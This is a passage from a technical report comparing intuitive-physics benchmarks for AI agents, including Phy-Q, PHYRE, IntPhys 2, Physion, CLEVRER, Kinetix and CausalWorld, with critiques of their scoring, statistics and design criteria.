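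The score also makes no adjustment for the volunteers' years of everyday experience with physics, which the learning agents lacked. François Chollet, whose paper is the source of Phy-Q's terms for generalization, argues that a measure of intelligence should take prior knowledge and experience into account. A low Phy-Q score shows that an agent performs far below adults, but not that it learns more slowly from the same experience.

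The volunteers and the agents did not have identical test sets either, so Xue and colleagues made a separate comparison using only the templates in the human study. The learning agents had trained on other tasks from those templates, which should have made the test easier for them. People still did far better, so easier templates for the volunteers cannot explain the whole difference.

### The check against competition levels

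Xue and colleagues checked Phy-Q against the 2021 AIBIRDS competition, and the four heuristic agents ranked in the same order on both. The check used eight levels and left out those with unrealistic effects. Each agent played every level five times, for 40 plays per agent.

| Agent | Phy-Q score | Share of competition plays passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bambirds | 14 | 27.3% |
| Eagle's Wing | 12 | 20.0% |
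| Datalab | 7 | 20.0% |
| Pig Shooter | −2 | 0% |

The order is the same in both columns only because Xue and colleagues used game points to separate Eagle's Wing (667,394) from Datalab (634,435), a difference of about 5%.

Bambirds' figure is also odd, because no whole number of successes in 40 plays gives 27.3%. Eleven successes would give 27.5%. If eleven is right, Bambirds passed three more plays than each of its two closest rivals, which could easily be luck. The 40 plays also covered only eight different levels, so they are less informative than plays on 40 different levels would be.

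Four agents can finish in 24 orders, so a random ranking would match the Phy-Q order about 4% of the time. But Pig Shooter was likely to come last, which leaves six orders for the other three. Their order also matches how recently each last won the competition (2019, 2018 and 2015), so almost any reasonable test of Angry Birds skill might have produced it.

The result is slightly more useful as a check on the weighting. Eagle's Wing has a higher pass rate than Bambirds in the thirteen scenarios, but Bambirds leads on both the Phy-Q score and the competition levels. Again, the evidence is about three plays. No learning agent took part, so the check does not show whether a trained network's Phy-Q score would predict its results in full levels.

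### Newer agents

No agent outside the original study seems to have a published Phy-Q score. NovPhy reuses five of the scenarios, including the two that the Phy-Q score leaves out, and reports plain pass rates for people and agents.

The closest thing to an updated comparison with people is *DeepPHY*'s test on commercial Angry Birds levels. Non-expert players cleared 64.7% of the levels, the best vision-language model 41.2%, and random play 17.6%. The model closed half the gap between random play and people. Xu and colleagues' trained system later cleared 47.1% of the same levels, closing about 63% of the gap.

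These percentages resemble the rearranged Phy-Q score but are not equivalent to it. DeepPHY does not sort its levels into scenarios or weight them, and random play succeeds about four times as often on DeepPHY as on Phy-Q. Comparing half the distance on DeepPHY with Bambirds' 14% on Phy-Q therefore does not measure progress.

To get a real Phy-Q score for a current model, a developer would have to run the model on the test tasks from the 30 held-out templates in the thirteen scenarios that count towards the score. The human data needed for the calculation is already in the repository, and the developer could also use it to check how much the score changes with equal weights or with first attempts only.

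## Other physics testbeds compared

Of the 16 physics testbeds that Melnik and colleagues surveyed in 2023, five let an agent act, including PHYRE and Phy-Q. The other eleven show a model a scene and require a judgement, a prediction or an answer to a question. Researchers do not have to remove the effect of aiming errors from the results of these tests, and can run them on almost any model that processes images or video. It is less clear whether a model that does well on them could also act well.

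### Pairs of possible and impossible videos

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) adapts the infant looking-time experiment to test machines. A model watches short videos made with a game engine and gives each one a plausibility score, which should be lower when something impossible happens. The videos test three principles: objects do not appear from nowhere or vanish, they keep their shape, and they move along continuous paths.

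The videos come in matched sets of four. In a set about existence, one or two objects appear, a screen hides them, and one or two objects are there when the screen drops. Two of the videos are possible (one object stays one, two stay two) and two are impossible (one becomes two, two become one). Every frame in the impossible videos also appears in the possible ones, so a model cannot succeed by judging frames separately. If it gives each opening a score *f* and each ending a score *g* and adds them, the possible videos total *f*(1) + *g*(1) + *f*(2) + *g*(2), and the impossible ones total *f*(1) + *g*(2) + *f*(2) + *g*(1), which is the same sum. A model must connect the ending with the beginning to tell the videos apart. Designers of action puzzles can only search for unintended solutions, so they have no equally strong protection against shortcuts.

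In other respects the design resembles a set of templates. Each principle has 18 scenarios, which combine two levels of visibility (the event happens in the open or behind a screen), three kinds of motion and one to three objects. For the test set, a program renders each scenario 200 times with different shapes, textures and camera positions. The training set contains 15,000 videos of only possible events, so a model trained on this set alone gets no examples of violations before the test.

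People made many errors on the test. Riochet and colleagues had 540 online participants rate 40 videos each. On existence, their error rate was 18% when the event was visible and 30% when it was hidden. On continuous paths, their error rate for hidden events was 47%, close to guessing. The researchers' own network, which predicted future frames, compared videos within a set correctly 93% of the time on existence when the event was visible, but did no better than chance when it was hidden.

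Seven years later, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that a model had almost solved the comparison of matched videos. The model, V-JEPA, learns from ordinary videos by predicting missing parts. It predicts each part's *representation*, the list of numbers with which the network encodes that part, rather than its pixels. The team measured surprise as the difference between the predicted representation of the next frames and the representation of the actual frames. V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, although nobody had trained it for the task. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models did only slightly better than untrained networks.

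V-JEPA scored much lower on two other sets of videos, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. On GRASP's collision videos, its advantage over untrained networks was not statistically significant. This gap is notable because nearly every puzzle in PHYRE and Phy-Q depends on a collision.

### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built *IntPhys 2*, a harder version of IntPhys, because models had nearly reached the top score on the original. It has realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods when objects are out of sight, and it adds a fourth principle, that solid objects cannot pass through one another. In one set of videos, a silver ball rolls down a path. The ball should hit a brick obstacle if one is in the way and roll on if the path is clear, so the same motion is possible in one video and impossible in another.

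The main set has 1,012 videos. Another 344 are held out with private answers, so researchers can get a score on them only by submitting results to Meta FAIR's leaderboard. This protects the test better than Phy-Q's split, whose test templates anyone can download. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Bordes and colleagues' study.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
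|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (predicts video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |

The models score close to chance, which is 50%. On the held-out set, the four models that predict video seem to be scored on pairs of videos, because each of their percentages matches a whole number of pairs out of 172. V-JEPA 2's 56.4% would then be 97 pairs, and random guessing would get at least that many right about 5% of the time.

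The human score is a majority vote of three people, which makes the gap between people and models look a little larger than it is. If their errors were independent, a single person would be right about 89% of the time on the main set and 83% on the held-out set. But Bordes and colleagues also favoured the models on the main set, by trying about a dozen settings for most of them and reporting the best result in each column.

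Bordes and colleagues point out that IntPhys 2 demands more short-term memory than earlier tests, and the models that predict video can process only a short stretch at a time. Once an object falls outside that stretch, a model cannot detect that it should have reappeared. The low scores therefore do not show that the models lack the four principles. But memory may not fully explain the scores, because the models also did badly with a fixed camera.

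The language models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may score far higher. *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on IntPhys 2. The models judged videos more accurately when given physical rules from similar labelled videos. Wang and colleagues still describe current multimodal models as substantially below people on such tests.

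### What a surprise score measures

A model's prediction error can rise for reasons unrelated to physics, such as fast motion or an unusual colour. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, using scenes in which a ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. The table shows which events are possible and how V-JEPA 2's average error compared across them.

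| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. Testing only with the opening would suggest that the model had learned that objects need support, while testing only with the platform would suggest that it had learned solidity backwards. IntPhys uses matched sets of four videos to detect this kind of response, because a model that reacts only to the motion gets one pair right and the other wrong.

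Hristov and colleagues also classified a video as impossible if the model's error exceeded a fixed threshold. This method classified 54% of new videos correctly and wrongly labelled about 69% of the possible ones as impossible. In another experiment, shifting the colours throughout a video lowered the error of a smaller version of the model.

A model can correctly rate an impossible video as more surprising than its possible twin without showing extra surprise at the violation itself. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible video departs from its twin, then compared a model's surprise there with its surprise over the whole video. For a small V-JEPA model, partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. Of the 66 pairs the model got right on the whole-video measure, 19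 showed no extra surprise at the violation. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

A pass in an action puzzle can mislead in the same way, if a lucky bounce solves the task.

### Reading physics from internal states

Some researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of its output. Without changing the model, they train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label, here "possible" or "impossible", from that activity.

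*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to compare V-JEPA 2 with video diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to generate a video. Diffusion models normally generate their own videos, so to get their internal states for existing ones, the researchers ran each model backwards from a real test video to noise in 100 steps and recorded the states along the way. They trained the probes on 60% of the videos and tested them on the rest.

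The probe on WAN, a small diffusion model, was right 81% of the time averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. All three diffusion models did better than all four video encoders. A probe on the compressed video that a diffusion model takes as input was only at chance accuracy, so the signal arises inside the model. In a separate test with a thrown ball, simple probes also recovered the ball's starting position and speed.

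These numbers are not comparable with V-JEPA's 98%. Garrido and colleagues compared the two videos of a pair and did not train anything on impossible events. Esmati and colleagues' probes classified each video alone, but were trained on labelled examples of violations. IntPhys renders every scenario many times, so a random split puts the same scenarios in both the training and test sets. The probe's result is therefore close to what this report calls within-template generalization.

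A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while WAN generated videos, and measured how much less plausible the results became. Noise in early layers reduced plausibility most, whereas the probes worked best on middle layers. This is some evidence that physical information influences generation, but it does not show that the signal the probes detect guides the video.

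On IntPhys 2, the advantage of diffusion models disappears. Esmati and colleagues' probes were right roughly 55% to 68% of the time for every model, and neither type of model was ahead on all four principles. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter score, under which a model passes a set only if both possible videos rank above both impossible ones. Random ranking would pass one set in six, because six pairs of videos are equally likely to take the top two places.

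| Model | Simple probe | Probe that follows changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 49.7 | 48.4 |

The diffusion model ranks near the top with the simple probe but last with the stronger one, so the ranking depends on the probe as much as on the model. The order of the best models could also easily change, because the test had only 51 sets and V-JEPA 2's result with the stronger probe had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across three training runs. None of these experiments justifies a general claim that one way of training video models teaches more physics than another.

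### Will the objects touch, and what if one were missing?

Physion, which Daniel Bear and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests prediction instead of judgement. The viewer sees the beginning of a simulated three-dimensional scene and has to say whether a red object will touch a yellow one. The eight scenarios are dominoes, support, collision, containment, dropping, rolling, linked objects and draped cloth. Phy-Q has no scenarios similar to those with linked objects or draped cloth.

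Physion uses the same question in every scenario, so a model needs no new instructions when the physics changes. It trains the part of each model that answers the question in three ways: on all the scenarios, on only the tested scenario, or on all the others. The third way is a harder test than Phy-Q's because the model has to answer about draped cloth, for example, after training only on rigid objects and other scenarios.

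People scored well above chance on Physion but were far from perfect. Models that work from video did worse than people, and those that represent separate objects generally did better than those that do not. Networks given the simulator's exact record of the objects did much better than the video models and made errors more like people's, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recovering the objects from images. In a later comparison, SlotFormer, a model that tracks separate objects and predicts their motion, answered about 67% of the questions correctly, compared with about 75% for people.

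CLEVRER, from Kexin Yi and colleagues (2020), covers only one physical situation, objects sliding and colliding on a flat surface, but tests understanding of it in more ways. Its 20,000 five-second videos come with about 300,000 questions, which ask what happened (*descriptive*), what caused an event (*explanatory*), what will happen next (*predictive*), or what would have happened without a certain object (*counterfactual*). The table shows the percentage of questions that three systems answered fully correctly.

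| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC, a general question-answering network | 86 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| NS-DR, which tracks objects and simulates their motion | 88 | 80 | 69 | 42 |
| Aloe (2021), a later network without a separate simulator | 94 | 96 | 88 | 76 |

A test with only descriptive questions would have rated MAC and NS-DR as almost equal. The other questions show that MAC could report a collision but not reason about it. Aloe's lead shows that a system does not need an explicit simulation to answer such questions, at least on familiar material. The test videos come from the same program as the training videos, so CLEVRER measures something close to within-template generalization. According to Xue and colleagues' comparison of testbeds, CLEVRER has no human results, so it is hard to say how close Aloe's 76% is to human performance.

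Both tests link each question to a piece of physics more cleanly than hand-made action templates do, but they don't require the model to find a good action. Physion supplies the event, and the model only has to predict its outcome.

### Removing blocks at the right moment

I-PHYRE, the game of removing blocks, is the closest to PHYRE of the testbeds that require action. It also tests timing, because removing a block too early or too late can make a plan fail. PHYRE cannot test timing, and Phy-Q has only two templates for it.

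Li, Wu and colleagues divided their 40 games into four splits of ten:

- The basic games each involve a simple physical concept, and agents train on them.
- The noisy games are versions of the basic ones with objects in different positions and at different angles.
- The compositional games combine ideas from different basic games.
- The multi-ball games contain several balls, so the player has to get all of them into the hole.

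The noisy split tests within-template generalization. The compositional split tests whether an agent can combine two rules, which Phy-Q's standard tests leave out because a Phy-Q agent trains on a single scenario. An agent that does well on the noisy games but badly on the compositional ones has learned the individual puzzles and cannot reuse their parts.

I-PHYRE is small, however, because it has no program that turns a game into a hundred variations. Each game therefore counts for a tenth of its split. *DeepPHY* showed that random play also solves many of the games within ten attempts. Li and colleagues found that people did clearly better than the learning agents, which planned the whole sequence in advance, decided while the objects were moving, or combined the two approaches.

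### Millions of random levels

Kinetix, from Michael Matthews and colleagues (2024), replaces hand-made training templates with random generation. A program assembles levels from balls, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch a red one. A level may involve a walking robot, a car, a grasping task or a simple video game. Matthews and colleagues trained one agent on tens of millions of these levels and tested it on 74 hand-designed ones.

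An agent cannot memorise its way through that much variety or reuse one level's solution idea on the next. The agent solved some of the hand-made levels without any practice on them. When the designers let it train further on a particular level, its earlier experience helped it learn much faster than an agent that started from nothing, and it solved some levels that the other agent never did.

Designers who generate levels at random cannot control what each level tests. Many of the levels are trivial or impossible, and the program cannot label a level as "rolling" or "relative weight". If an agent fails, the designers have no family of related puzzles to examine. Kinetix also requires a decision at every moment, so a failure may come from poor control as easily as from a poor understanding of physics. For its test, Kinetix uses hand-made levels instead, which suggests that variety is more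 useful for training than for finding out what an agent has learned.

### Adjustable physics for a robot

CausalWorld, which Ossama Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2020, simulates a robot with three fingers that has to push, lift and stack blocks into a given shape. In each task, a researcher can change the mass, size or colour of a block, the friction of the floor or the shape of the goal without changing anything else. Each of these variables has one range of values for training and another for testing.

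This lets researchers compare two tasks that differ in only one respect, which Phy-Q's scenarios do not allow. If an agent reliably stacks light blocks but drops heavy ones of the same size and colour, weight is the likely cause. A score for a whole scenario would leave the researcher to guess. NovPhy later brought similar changes of physics to Angry Birds, but as eight fixed novelties instead of adjustable values.

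CausalWorld tests reasoning less directly than a hand-made puzzle does. Pushing a block to a marked spot requires good control of three fingers, not a clever idea, so a low score mostly reflects poor dexterity, a factor that Phy-Q tries to remove. Reinforcement learning on such a robot also takes a long time, and the designers' agents had trouble with the harder stacking tasks even when the physics stayed the same. The benchmark works best for measuring how well an agent can still use a skill it has already learned when conditions change.

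### Does good prediction bring good action?

Prediction tests would be an easier substitute for action tests if models that predict well also acted well. Girdhar and colleagues examined this on PHYRE in a 2020 study of forward prediction. In their agents, a *forward predictor* takes the starting scene, with the ball already in place, and predicts how everything will move. A classifier then estimates from the predicted motion whether the attempt will succeed. The agent evaluates many candidate placements this way and tries the most promising first.

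The team compared predictors that receive a list of objects and their positions with predictors that work directly on the image. The best agent reached an AUCCESS of 80.0 on familiar one-ball templates and 40.3 on unseen ones. The original deep Q-network, which does not predict motion, scored 77.6 and 36.8. Prediction helped a little in both tests, but the gain on unseen templates was well within the variation between PHYRE's ten splits.

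Girdhar and colleagues also found that a predictor that produced more accurate images did not necessarily make a better agent. A predictor can place every object within a few pixels of its true position and still miss the event that matters for the task, for example by predicting that the green ball stops at the edge of the platform when it actually rolls off. A predictor with less accurate images that gets this event right would be more useful to the agent.

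Good predictions can also lead to poor actions because few of the possible actions in a puzzle work, whereas about half of the answers in a test such as Physion are "yes". Suppose that 1% of ball placements solve a task, roughly the rate on DeepPHY's grid, and that a predictor is equally accurate on placements that work and placements that do not. The table shows how often a placement that is predicted to work actually does.

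| Predictor's accuracy | Share of its "yes" placements that work |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% |

A predictor with 95% accuracy would do better than people do on Physion. But if only 100 of 10,000 placements work, it would accept 95 of those and also 495 of the 9,900 that fail, so an agent that picked at random among the accepted placements would fail about five times out of six. The agent could do better by trying the placements with the highest estimates first, if those estimates are reliable. Still, a score on balanced questions is weak evidence of how an agent will do when it has to search.

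Later work on PHYRE supports this. Li and colleagues trained a motion predictor that made far larger errors on unseen templates, where an agent would most need accurate predictions. Most vision-language models did no better on PHYRE when researchers asked them to predict before acting.

Prediction can still help an agent act. An agent with a perfect simulator could solve every one-ball task in PHYRE by simulating enough placements, and people seem to use a rough simulation when they play Virtual Tools. But the results show that a predictor has to be accurate about the decisive event, in unfamiliar scenes, for actions that mostly fail. Video tests measure none of these directly. Riochet and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their IntPhys test does not measure how well a system can use its understanding. They compared it to testing one component of a program, which is useful for diagnosis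 but does not guarantee that the whole program works.

Xue and colleagues rank action above prediction, citing Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that puts applying knowledge above understanding it. That ranking fits Phy-Q less well than they suggest. An agent can choose a good shot by recognising a familiar layout, without predicting anything, and correctly predicting how a long chain of dominoes will fall may be harder. Tests of action and tests of prediction are better seen as complementary.

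### The testbeds side by side

| Testbed | What it asks for | What it varies | What it holds out | Compared with hand-made action templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Place one or two balls | Positions and sizes, within 50 templates | New tasks, or whole templates | – |
| Phy-Q | Shoot birds at pigs | Positions and distractors, within 75 templates | New tasks, or templates of a known scenario | – |
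| IntPhys | Score a video's plausibility | Visibility, motion, number and look of objects | All impossible events | Blocks frame-by-frame shortcuts, but needs no action |
| IntPhys 2 | Judge a video's plausibility | Scenes, cameras and time out of sight | Answers to 344 videos | Protects the answers, but also tests memory |
| Physion | Predict whether two objects will touch | Objects and layouts in eight scenarios | New scenes, or a whole scenario | Covers cloth and linked objects, but chooses the event for the model |
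| CLEVRER | Answer questions about collisions | Objects, paths and questions | New videos of the same kind | Separates describing from explaining, but covers one situation |
| I-PHYRE | Remove blocks at the right times | 40 fixed games | Shifted, combined and multi-ball games | Tests timing and combination, but has few games |
| Kinetix | Control motors and thrusters | Almost everything, at random | 74 hand-made levels | Prevents memorising, but does not identify the physics in a level |
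| CausalWorld | Move and stack blocks with a robot | Mass, size, friction, colour and goal | Ranges of these values | Isolates one variable, but demands skilled control |

Newer testbeds add the chance to experiment, as in Interphyre, by Chandra and colleagues, and PhysMent, by Chan and colleagues.

### Testing the Phy-Q authors' six criteria

Xue and colleagues, who built Phy-Q, compared it with thirteen other benchmarks and competitions on six criteria. Only Phy-Q meets all six, but this could simply reflect their choice of criteria. The table shows how many of the other thirteen meet each criterion.

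| Criterion | Others that meet it |
|---|---|
| Tests generalization within a physical scenario | 6 |
| Sorts its tasks into scenarios | 6 |
| Generates tasks or variations with a program | 11 |
| Contains objects that can break | 1 |
| Lets an agent act and observe the result | 8 |
| Includes data from human players | 5 |

The criterion about breakable objects looks the most tailored, since the only other entry that meets it is the AIBIRDS competition, which uses the same video game. Xue and colleagues defend it by arguing that a robot lifting a cup must use enough force to hold it but not so much that it breaks. That is a fair point about robots, but a testbed can still test intuitive physics well without breakable objects. For example, the lack of breakable balls does not make PHYRE or Physion a weaker test of rolling.

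Removing that criterion does not change the result, however. No other testbed meets the remaining five, and the same is true if any other single criterion goes. Phy-Q loses its unique position only when two go together:

- Without breakable objects and human data, CausalWorld matches it.
- Without breakable objects and action, IntPhys, Physion and CoPhy, a test about predicting the effect of a changed starting scene, match it.
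- Without the two criteria about scenarios, AIBIRDS matches it.

The combination of action, scenarios and human data was therefore new, and this part of the claim does not depend on a convenient choice in the comparison. That comparison dates from 2021, before I-PHYRE, which combines action with human results and tests of generalization by concept but has no task generator.

A yes-or-no criterion doesn't show how well a testbed meets it. IntPhys and Phy-Q both get a tick for generalization within a scenario, but IntPhys tests on new renderings of the same 18 scenarios, while Phy-Q tests on new templates. Both also get a tick for human data, although IntPhys had 540 participants and Phy-Q had 20.

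Other testbeds would be better by other criteria. PHYRE uses ten different splits and automatically checks that each task has a solution, while Phy-Q does neither. CausalWorld lets users change one physical variable at a time. IntPhys 2 keeps some of its answers private. Physion and CausalWorld are three-dimensional.

Melnik and colleagues, who built none of the main testbeds here, classified them by the physical concepts involved and by how an agent can learn an object's properties. They list only collision and falling for both Phy-Q and PHYRE, but five concepts for Physion, including stacking and draping. Xue and colleagues, however, call Phy-Q's fifteen scenarios the more comprehensive set. The counts differ because Xue and colleagues include planning and choosing between objects, while Melnik and colleagues count only basic kinds of physical event.

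Their scheme also separates properties visible in a single picture from those that only an interaction reveals, such as the masses of two identical-looking blocks. Only two of the 16 testbeds, CoPhy and ComPhy, include the second kind. In Phy-Q, an agent can infer a block's mass from its material and size, so it never has to push the block to find out. Learning an object's properties by interacting with it is a basic part of handling real objects, but none of Xue and colleagues' six criteria covers it.
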